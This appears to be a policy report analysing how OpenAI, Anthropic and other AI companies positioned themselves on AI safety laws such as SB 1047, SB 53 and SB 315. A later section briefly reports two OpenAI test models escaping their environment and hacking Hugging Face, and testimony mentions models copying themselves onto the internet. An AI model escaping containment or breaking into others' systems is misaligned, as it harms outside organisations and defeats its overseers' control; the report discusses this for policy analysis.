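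The text only partly supports that warning. It doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. But answering an evaluator's questions three times a year would take staff time away from other work, and a company might choose to delay a model rather than release it just before a critical report. The start date is a more serious problem, because the audits and evaluations could begin as early as January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to publish standards for evaluators. The associations' complaint about missing standards is therefore stronger in Massachusetts than in Illinois, where developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

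Each company had described a strategy that fits its position. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the company wanted large states to pass matching laws that would serve as a national standard. He said those states were going to regulate anyway, and the question for OpenAI was "what kind" of regulation it would be. Anthropic hopes that each state will go further than the last, according to the legal site Terms.Law (2026). Both strategies favored SB 315, so support for that bill could not distinguish them, but only OpenAI's called for opposing the Massachusetts bill. Lehane's account in May was therefore a good guide to what OpenAI did in August, even though it was partly an account of self-interest.

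OpenAI's support for SB 315 surprised one of the company's critics, Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode, who told Politico that he would have expected it to push for a version without audits. Anyone who shared his expectation should have thought better of OpenAI in May, though perhaps only slightly, because the audit checks only whether a company keeps its own promises.

Anthropic had its own reasons to find these laws easy to accept. Its head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, said that SB 315 formalized measures leading labs already followed voluntarily, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, so the Massachusetts rules would require less change from it than from some rivals. Schweikert reports that Anthropic, a state agency, the Secure AI group and Senate Republicans contributed to amendments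 to SB 315. Among other things, the amendments moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert doesn't say who asked for which change.

The companies also disagreed about liability. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company supported such approaches because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill would have given both companies the same protection from lawsuits, though that protection is worth most to a company that expects to need it. Anthropic's opposition is better evidence than its support for SB 315 because Anthropic was giving up legal protection that had value to it.

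Anthropic's campaign in Massachusetts has cost it less. Days before the Senate vote, State House News Service's *Poll* (2026) reported that 65% of residents in a survey sponsored by Anthropic were more concerned than excited about AI. A sponsor can choose the questions and the timing, so the poll is better treated as advocacy than as independent evidence of public opinion.

### Positions and market position

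If a company's market position determined its views on regulation, companies in similar positions should have agreed. The table compares three traits that might affect those views. A model is "open" here if anyone can download and run it.

| Company | Place in frontier AI | Models | Other large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | Mostly closed | Few |
| Anthropic | Leader | Closed | Few |
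| Google | Leader | Closed, with smaller open ones | Advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Follower | Best known for open ones | Social media, advertising |
| Microsoft | Sells other companies' leading models and builds its own | Mixed | Software, cloud computing |
| xAI | Follower | Mostly closed | Ties to Musk's other companies |

Whether a company is a leader in AI is, on its own, a poor predictor of which bills it supports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all leaders, and they split over SB 1047, federal preemption and legislation in Massachusetts. Musk supported SB 1047 although xAI was a young company trying to catch up. He had warned about AI for years, but he was also a bitter rival of OpenAI, which the bill would have restricted, so his support could have come from concern about AI or from rivalry.

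Meta's practice of releasing models for download explains part of its record. A company can't shut down copies that other people have already downloaded, and SB 1047 could have exposed it to legal claims over what they did with those copies. Both problems were smaller under SB 53, which Meta called a step in the right direction after it passed. But open release can't explain why Google, which keeps its best models closed, also opposed SB 1047.

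Whether a company has other lines of business seems to matter more. The two companies that endorsed SB 315 do little besides AI, while Google and Meta left the subject to associations that oppose many kinds of technology regulation. A conglomerate may worry that a requirement for outside audits will spread to its other products. A company that sells only AI depends more on the public's trust in AI, and Lehane cited public confidence as one reason for government to play a role. But with only six companies, two of them endorsers, this is a guess. The same pattern would appear if OpenAI and Anthropic had more employees who worried about catastrophe.

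### The charge of regulatory capture

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to accuse AI executives of seeking rules to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a wave of state bills that he thought harmed startups.

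Andreessen had a real proposal to object to. In 2023, OpenAI was openly calling for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler thought established firms would want. SB 1047 then tested the broader claim that strict safety rules favor the leading companies. If those companies had believed this, they should have backed the bill. But OpenAI and Google opposed it, Meta lobbied against it, and Anthropic viewed it favorably only after amendments, without fully endorsing it.

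SB 1047 is an imperfect test because it applied only to very expensive models, so most of its direct costs would have fallen on the leading companies. They could have opposed it and still wanted a license requirement that kept newcomers out. But many investors and startups, including Andreessen's firm, had argued that the bill would hurt small companies. If they were right, the leaders opposed a bill that would have burdened their smaller competitors. Their opposition is therefore evidence against the claim that they welcome any strict rule, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they want licensing to keep newcomers out.

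The capture charge could still hold, because a company may fight a strict rule and then promote a mild one that suits it, as Philip Morris did when it sued the FDA and later asked for a law of its own design. SB 53 and SB 315 could be such mild rules. They require paperwork that the leading developers mostly produce already, and passing them may reduce the demand for anything stronger. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that SB 315 also bars cities and counties from regulating AI themselves. This benefits companies that want uniform rules.

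This reply fits OpenAI's record well, because Lehane described much the same strategy in public. It gives less support to the accusation that the companies want to crush startups. SB 315 exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, and Anthropic answered Sacks by pointing to the similar exemption in SB 53. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, told Illinois legislators that audits would still consume startups' capital. He argued that the definition of a frontier model could reach companies that build on larger models, and that $500 million would soon not be much revenue. He may be right about the future, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor.

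Mild rules would also do little to weaken the endorsers' large rivals. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, objected that SB 315 carries penalties of up to $3 million. Google and Meta could pay that many times over. An audit rule might embarrass a rival with poor safety practices, but OpenAI's support is more plausibly an attempt to avoid a stricter law than to raise rivals' costs.

Anthropic's record fits the reply less well, because the company backed a stricter rule in Massachusetts when a milder one was available. It might still hope that frequent evaluations would slow its rivals more than itself, which is possible because it already publishes risk reports. The charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing with evidence that the evaluations would cost OpenAI or Google much more than they would cost Anthropic.

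Opposing regulation can also be a form of capture, as Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande pointed out in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The 17 AI policy experts they interviewed worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They worried less about rules so strict that only large companies could comply. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers discuss, as a channel for industry influence. They identified advocacy in 13 interviews and the capture of academic research, for example through funding, in 10.

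Interviews with 17 people show what informed observers feared, not how often it happened, and a different group might have had different fears. Still, the study shows that the test is incomplete. The leaders' opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against capture in Andreessen's sense, but the veto itself might have been capture in the experts' sense. Preemption raises the same question. The Senate Commerce Committee's undated *List of Supporting Organizations*, probably for the 2025 moratorium, includes Google and Meta alongside Andreessen and Sacks. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so the people who accuse others of seeking favorable rules also have a financial interest in the rules.

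The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned against inferring regulatory capture just because a rule suits a company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), he and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for the change.

New York's RAISE Act meets part of this standard. The law moved toward what industry wanted, and OpenAI lobbied for that result. Lehane told Politico that the company had particular success shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, and Calvin said OpenAI had watered down New York's. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. It is less clear whether the public lost by the change in New York's law. The NYU center regards audits as useful accountability,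 while CCIA thinks they are premature without standards. The case for capture is therefore stronger in New York than in Illinois, where the legislature kept its audits despite the associations' opposition.

### Spending on elections

Companies and their executives have also put money into elections. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes what it regards as a patchwork of state rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its federal filing for the second half of that year listed about $50 million in donations, half from Andreessen Horowitz and half from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Politico reported that by May 2026 the super PAC's network had spent well over $1 million opposing the House campaign of Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act.

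Meta put about $45 million into a committee for state races around the country and $20 million into one for California. Politico reported in May that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Soon afterward the group committed $450,000 to supporting Bores, so money from people at both companies went toward the same primary. Public First Action is a nonprofit and does not have to name its donors, so the total on this side is harder to establish from filings.

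Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI has said that the company itself doesn't fund super PACs. That distinction matters when judging OpenAI's statements, but anyone predicting its conduct can't ignore how its president spends $12.5 million or more. In the same month that OpenAI endorsed a bill modeled partly on New York's law, a group he funded was trying to keep that law's sponsor out of Congress. The two actions don't strictly contradict each other, because Bores had originally sought a tougher law than the one Hochul signed, and someone could accept the final version while opposing the politician who wanted more.

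Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* observed that opposing preemption also put Anthropic at odds with the administration at a time when most technology companies were trying to please it. The columnist doubted that the lobbying would make much difference, but thought AI researchers might see Anthropic as more principled, which would help it recruit them.

Anthropic's $20 million is stronger evidence of support for regulation than the $1 million Exxon gave to the carbon tax campaign, and not only because it is larger. Exxon supported a tax that had little chance of passing, while Anthropic paid to elect people who might pass rules it would then have to obey. A company that secretly hoped those rules would fail would be unlikely to do that. But a company that wanted the rules in order to burden its competitors would have as much reason to donate as one that wanted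 them for safety.

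## OpenAI's positions on regulation from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024 and endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026, although both bills called for outside audits. OpenAI's history might explain the change, though a comparison with its competitors can't. Its leaders have talked about regulation since before the company existed, and its funding, its rivals and the US government have all changed since then.

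| Date | What OpenAI or its leaders said | Funding and corporate form | Competition and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Sam Altman urges governments to regulate superhuman AI | OpenAI starts in December, as a nonprofit | Altman expects such AI to be decades away |
| September 2022 | Asks EU officials not to treat GPT-3 as high-risk | A nonprofit has controlled a profit-making arm since 2019, with Microsoft as its main investor | The EU is drafting its AI Act. ChatGPT is two months away |
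| May 2023 | Altman suggests licensing the most capable models | Microsoft has invested $13 billion | ChatGPT leads its market. Biden is president |
| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 and asks for federal rules | About to raise $6.6 billion | Anthropic, Google and Meta have narrowed the gap. Biden is still president |
| March 2025 | Proposes a voluntary federal framework and preemption | Negotiating a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank | The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released its R1 model. Trump is president |
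| August 2025 | Asks California to accept other agreements in place of its own rules | Restructuring its profit-making arm | The Senate has rejected a moratorium on state AI laws |
| May 2026 | Endorses SB 315 | Since October 2025, a for-profit company with a legal public mission, under nonprofit control | Congress is deadlocked on preemption. Anthropic is a close rival |
| August 2026 | Asks California to toughen SB 53, but opposes the Massachusetts proposal | Same form | OpenAI's models hacked another company in July |

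### Early support for regulation

In March 2015 Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he urged every government to regulate the development of machine intelligence that surpasses humans. He wanted companies to periodically show a new agency what their systems could do. Past a certain point, he wrote, regulators might require developers to work on computers cut off from the internet, have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of their code. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post that week. The personal site jeanne-s, which is critical of OpenAI, quotes him as writing around the same time that the company would "aggressively support all regulations".

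Altman had no AI company to protect in March 2015 and little to gain from the post, so it is fairly good evidence of what he believed then, but much weaker evidence of what he would do once he had products and investors. He also dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country get ahead, writing that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome American companies' head start. OpenAI later cited that worry in opposing state laws.

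By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The draft put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. TIME magazine used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had asked for in private. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official said the employees did not explain what good regulation would look like.

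OpenAI answered that question in September with a seven-page white paper. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also made more specific requests:

- Officials should drop an amendment covering AI that produces text or images people could mistake for human work, because another part of the Act already required labels.
- Minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should not count as high-risk.
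- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy assessment.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment. Officials had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI was not solely responsible. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that it had commented on the draft based on its experience.

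The white paper came eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for regulation. The lobbying looked like a secret retreat from his testimony because TIME published the documents a month after he testified. The two positions can also be consistent, because someone could reasonably think GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors would need a license. But the white paper shows how OpenAI responded to a binding rule that would have applied to a product it was already selling.

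### The 2023 Senate testimony

Testifying under oath on May 16, 2023, Altman said that government intervention "will be critical" and that the United States "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When a senator asked which reforms he would make, Altman listed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. One test he proposed was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He did not support the six-month pause in training that an open letter had called for that spring.

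None of this committed OpenAI to any particular bill. Soon afterward Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described in *Governance of superintelligence* how governments might oversee AI far more capable than people. The political blog Jabberwocking picked out a passage exempting models below "a significant capability threshold" from burdens such as licenses and audits. The blogger guessed that superintelligence was about 20 years away and concluded that OpenAI wanted AI left alone until then. That reading was too harsh, because Altman's testimony covered highly capable models well short of superintelligence. But the blogger had identified a real weakness in the testimony as evidence, which is that a company risks little when its chief executive endorses a license that applies only to future models, especially if Congress may never create one.

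Altman was less welcoming of the European law that was close to passing. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The threat may have been a bargaining tactic, but it predicted OpenAI's response to a strict bill the following year better than the testimony did.

### From federal rules to voluntary ones

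In OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. His main reasons were that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the US lead over China (OpenAI, 2024). He would leave matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

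Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and a proposed state board only to argue that a state shouldn't be in charge of them. He did not propose a better version of either.

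He also named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. The others would have funded access to research resources and education about AI. As the letter describes them, none would have required anything of frontier developers, whereas Altman had suggested licenses and compulsory tests 15 months earlier.

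In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In March Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" (Lehane, 2025). Participating companies would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. The government would also offer them intelligence about threats and an easier path to federal contracts. Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that the AI Safety Institute could be the industry's main point of contact with the government.

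Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI had been "loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two ago". He added that OpenAI and most other leading developers had already agreed under Biden to testing similar to that in the new proposal, so the proposal offered the government little that it didn't have. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down.

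In August, while SB 53 was moving through California's legislature, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. Without naming the bill, he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to federal testing. Lehane reasonably argues that federal testers have access to classified expertise that a state lacks. But under his proposal, a developer could have met California's requirements solely through a federal agreement whose terms it had negotiated itself.

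### Support for state laws in 2026

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315 before the legislature passed it (Zimmermann, 2026). The SB 315 endorsement is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept the rule, because it came when it could still affect whether the bill passed. In July, OpenAI singled out the annual audits for praise in an opinion piece for the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper.

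Lehane calls OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws "reverse federalism". Politico described it as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering. In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presented the California, New York and Illinois laws more positively, as progress toward a common baseline. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a backup plan can still produce laws that its supporters think are good.

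In April, OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. OpenAI's support for both bills suggests it was more willing to accept inspections than lawsuits.

OpenAI next changed its position after two models it was testing in July escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although SB 53 did not require it to. On August 21 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for attempts to break into other organizations' systems.

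Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the change could create a regulatory "moat" against newer companies, though he added that the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53's revenue exemption would limit this effect at first. Larger rivals are a more plausible target. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would benefit if the law imposed similar costs on them.

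A company would have asked for this rule whether it was worried about another escape or about its reputation. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier, so OpenAI may also have expected some new rule and wanted to shape it. The request had little chance of becoming law quickly, because California's legislative session was about to end. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, still welcomed the request. He said that policymakers are surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

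OpenAI later supported bills that the legislature had passed. On August 28 it wrote to Newsom in favor of SB 1119, which would protect children who use companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). On September 9 it endorsed SB 1119 and three other bills awaiting Newsom's decision, according to Forkast. Forkast describes one of the three, SB 813, as mandating independent risk assessments. Another would set standards for AI auditors, and the third deals with biological threats.

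### Four explanations for the changes

New funding, a closer rival, a new government or a different kind of rule could each have changed OpenAI's position. For each position, the table shows which of these had changed since the previous one.

| Change in position | New money | Closer rival | New government | Different kind of rule | What the timing supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2022: from wanting regulation to narrowing the EU's | Yes | Unclear | Yes in the US, but the rule was European | Yes, it covered current products | Money or the rule |
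| 2022 to 2023: toward licensing | Yes | Google was responding to ChatGPT | No | Yes, it covered future models | The rule |
| 2023 to 2024: against SB 1047 | Expected soon | Yes | No | Yes, a state bill close to passing | A rival or the rule, with money possible |
| 2024 to March 2025: toward voluntary rules | Under negotiation | Yes | Yes | Yes, an open request for ideas | The government or a rival |
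| March to August 2025: toward accepting equivalent agreements | Yes | No clear change | No | Yes, a milder state bill | The rule |
| 2025 to May 2026: for audits in Illinois | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, close to existing state laws | The rule |
| May to August 2026: for a tougher SB 53, against Massachusetts | No clear change | No clear change | No | Yes | The hack for SB 53, and the rule for Massachusetts |

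The timing counts against the simple explanation that investors make a company hostile to regulation. Microsoft announced its largest investment in January 2023, four months before Altman asked for licensing, and OpenAI had raised far more by the time it endorsed SB 315. Money may still have mattered in August 2024, when OpenAI was preparing to raise $6.6 billion and SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

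Explaining OpenAI's positions by competition from a closer rival has a similar problem. If competition made OpenAI resist rules in 2024 and 2025, it should have resisted them more in 2026, when Anthropic was roughly level with it. The change of government can't explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, because Biden was still president. It explains much better why OpenAI stopped asking for binding federal rules, since the Trump administration had signaled a hands-off approach and invited proposals.

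The explanation that OpenAI was responding to different kinds of rules fits every row, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Any two bills differ somehow, so an observer can always find a difference that seems to explain why OpenAI backed one and opposed the other. To be testable, the explanation has to specify which differences matter. One possibility is that OpenAI supports rules that make its existing practices compulsory and resists rules that let outsiders decide whether those practices are good enough. That fits the EU white paper, the August 2025 letter, SB 315 and the Massachusetts proposal. It doesn't fit the licensing agency of 2023, unless Altman thought the agency was a distant prospect, and it doesn't fit SB 813 if Forkast's description is right.

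### Causes that moved together

OpenAI's change of position in March 2025 is the hardest to explain because so much else changed at once. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, and OpenAI was negotiating with SoftBank within weeks of that. Suppose there was a 70% chance that OpenAI would have proposed voluntary rules in response to the new government alone, and the same chance that it would have done so in response to DeepSeek alone. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is then one, so the submission isn't evidence for either over the other.

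The reasons given in the submission don't settle the matter either. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and he opened with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. A company could have made the claim about DeepSeek because it was worried about China, or because it knew the new administration was. Kwon had also cited competition with China in opposing SB 1047 five months before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek strengthened an argument that OpenAI was already making.

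A longer timeline helps separate possible causes only if they change at different times. It can rule out Trump as a cause of the 2024 letter, but the presidency has changed hands only once since ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what OpenAI would have asked of a Harris administration after R1. It also leaves out other changes, such as the turnover on OpenAI's board after it fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left, and the new board might have made OpenAI less willing to accept regulation in 2024 even without new money or rivals.

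Other companies faced DeepSeek and Trump at the same time as OpenAI, so their responses provide some of the missing evidence. Meyer's comparison shows that Google also asked for preemption in March 2025 but was open to federal regulation of specific uses of AI. Anthropic asked for a strong government role in evaluating the security of models. So neither event forced a frontier developer to propose purely voluntary rules. Something particular to OpenAI must have contributed, but the companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether it was money, leadership or strategy.

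### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI explains its positions by saying that it has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones and has objected to the drafting of particular laws. That explanation fits some of its record well. The EU white paper dealt with specific wording, and some of its requests, such as quicker safety updates, would have been sensible from anyone. Kwon's letter against SB 1047 was almost entirely about which level of government should act. According to The Next Web, Lehane told the Guardian in August 2026 that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards.

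OpenAI's March 2025 submission does not fit well with the view that the company wanted binding federal rules, which it could have requested even from an unreceptive government. A footnote in the submission acknowledges that preempting state laws would take an act of Congress, so OpenAI was already asking for federal legislation. The legislation it described would have removed duties to states without creating any to the federal government. This weakens a defense OpenAI might offer, that it asked for what was achievable.

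The part of OpenAI's account about drafting doesn't explain much about its position on SB 1047, for the reason Wiener gave. The preference for uniform rules explains OpenAI's opposition in Massachusetts, but not its request to toughen SB 53. A tougher SB 53 would have made California's law differ from those in New York and Illinois until those states copied it. OpenAI's account is a fairly good guide to which level of government the company wants to make the rules, but a poor guide to how strict it wants them to be.

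jeanne-s goes further, arguing that a company can always reject the current proposal and say that it is waiting for a better one. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's position in 2024 and 2025. The post also claims that OpenAI opposes or weakens every binding rule, or backs alternatives that shield it from accountability. SB 315 is a counterexample, because it is a binding law with compulsory audits and OpenAI endorsed it before it passed.

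### What the 2023 testimony would have predicted

Suppose an observer in May 2023 took Altman's testimony at face value and gave an 80% chance to each of five predictions about the next two calendar years.

| Prediction | What happened | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 OpenAI will support federal work on AI safety | It endorsed a bill backing the AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| In 2024 it will support a bill requiring tests or audits of the most capable models, if one comes close to passing | It opposed SB 1047 | No |
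| In 2025 it will ask the federal government for licenses or compulsory tests | It proposed a voluntary framework | No |
| In 2025 it will support a state bill requiring safety frameworks and incident reports | It withheld support from SB 53 until Newsom signed it | No |
| In 2025 it will agree to let outsiders test its models | It committed to federal evaluations | Yes |

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Each correct prediction here scores 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, for an average of 0.40. The observer would have scored 0.25 by ignoring the testimony and giving every prediction a 50% chance.

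A cynic who gave each prediction a 20% chance would have scored 0.28, which is also slightly worse than guessing. An observer would have done much better by expecting OpenAI to keep its word about voluntary cooperation but resist binding rules. Giving 80% to the first and last predictions and 20% to the others would have scored 0.04. Those numbers are easy to choose in hindsight, and five different predictions would have produced different scores. But an observer had some reason to choose them by late June 2023, when TIME published the white paper in which OpenAI offered its own safety measures as grounds for lighter rules.

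Someone who read Altman's testimony more literally might object that he never promised to support state laws, and would drop the prediction about SB 53 and limit the one about SB 1047 to federal bills. That would have avoided two mistakes, but the prediction for March 2025 would still have been wrong. The testimony looks like a better guide over a longer period. Altman asked for independent audits in May 2023, and in May 2026 OpenAI endorsed a bill that required them.

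## Anthropic's positions on regulation and its leaked draft bill

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has presented itself as the frontier developer most concerned about catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says part of the company's reasoning is that a leading developer can take part in policy discussions in Washington and argue for strict rules. The rules Anthropic asks for there are therefore a fair test of how it describes itself. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, so observers could compare its stated and private positions within months.

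| Date | Anthropic's position | Funding | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Asks California to amend SB 1047 | Amazon has invested $4 billion | Other large developers dislike the bill |
| August 2024 | Tells Governor Newsom that the amended bill is probably worth having | No change | The bill is about to pass |
| June 2025 | Opposes a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Raised $3.5 billion in March, at a valuation of $61.5 billion | The freeze is part of a bill that Trump wants |
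| September 2025 | Endorses SB 53 | Has just raised $13 billion, at $183 billion | The bill is about to pass |
| February 2026 | Refuses the Pentagon's terms for using its models | Raises $30 billion, at $380 billion | The government blacklists the company |
| June 2026 | Publishes its Advanced AI Framework | Has raised $65 billion, at nearly $1 trillion, and filed to go public | Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws |
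| October 2026 | Its draft federal bill leaks | No new round | A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House |

Lawfare advises policymakers to treat the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with some skepticism, because the company's fast-rising valuation may affect his analysis. That is sensible advice, but the funding rounds don't explain the company's positions in any simple way. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 within a week of announcing a $13 billion round. After the $65 billion round, it backed the Massachusetts proposal, one of the strictest it has supported, and also circulated the federal draft, which its critics consider one of the weakest.

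### Two letters on SB 1047

Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047, in July 2024, offered support only if legislators changed the bill. A passage quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would hold a developer responsible if a catastrophe happened, instead of deciding in advance which precautions the developer must take. Anthropic argued for this on the grounds that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and developers were still working out the best practices.

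Deterrence works less well for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent an even bigger one. The letter's solution was therefore weakest for the risks Anthropic talked about most, though it was reasonable to worry that officials would write bad rules for a young technology.

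Legislators accepted much of the request. They stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, though he could still ask a court to order a developer to stop doing something dangerous. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain of this, and Newsom later vetoed the bill.

Amodei later described the July letter as an attempt to save the bill, though critics could see it as an attempt to weaken it. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻, describes his long post of December 2026. In it, he wrote that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He said that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, written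 most of the amendment letter and telephoned the governor.

Amodei was defending the company, so he had a motive to tell the story this way. But other people took part in those conversations and could contradict him, which makes his account more credible than a description of his private intentions. The August letter also supports it. If Anthropic had asked for amendments only to weaken the bill, it could have kept quiet once it got them. Instead, it wrote to the governor in favor of the bill, which its large competitors opposed.

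### Preemption and SB 53

In June 2025 Amodei published an essay in the *New York Times* opposing the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked Congress for federal transparency rules instead. The freeze would have spared Anthropic from state rules, so he was opposing a measure that would have benefited his own company.

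Anthropic gave up less by endorsing SB 53 that September, because the bill's requirements, it wrote, "would formalize practices" it already followed. The endorsement was poor evidence of what Anthropic would say about a rule that could take one of its models off the market.

### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded that the company drop its bans on military use of its models for domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the government responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist.

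The government also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued, and a district court temporarily blocked both measures as probably unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The department could still choose another supplier. Amodei visited the White House in April, and relations reportedly improved. But by June the two sides were still in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had refused to reconsider the company's designation as a security risk.

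The refusal was a costly signal, because a company that didn't care about surveillance or autonomous weapons would have had little reason to lose a large customer over them. If half of the companies that cared about the two limits would have held out, and one in twenty of those that didn't, the likelihood ratio would be ten. The actual ratio may be somewhat lower, because refusing could also attract customers and recruits who disliked the government's demand. Anthropic's investors don't seem to have minded, since the company raised $65 billion within about three months. Only the losses Anthropic expected when it refused count toward the signal. It must have known it could lose the contract, but it may not have foreseen the blacklist.

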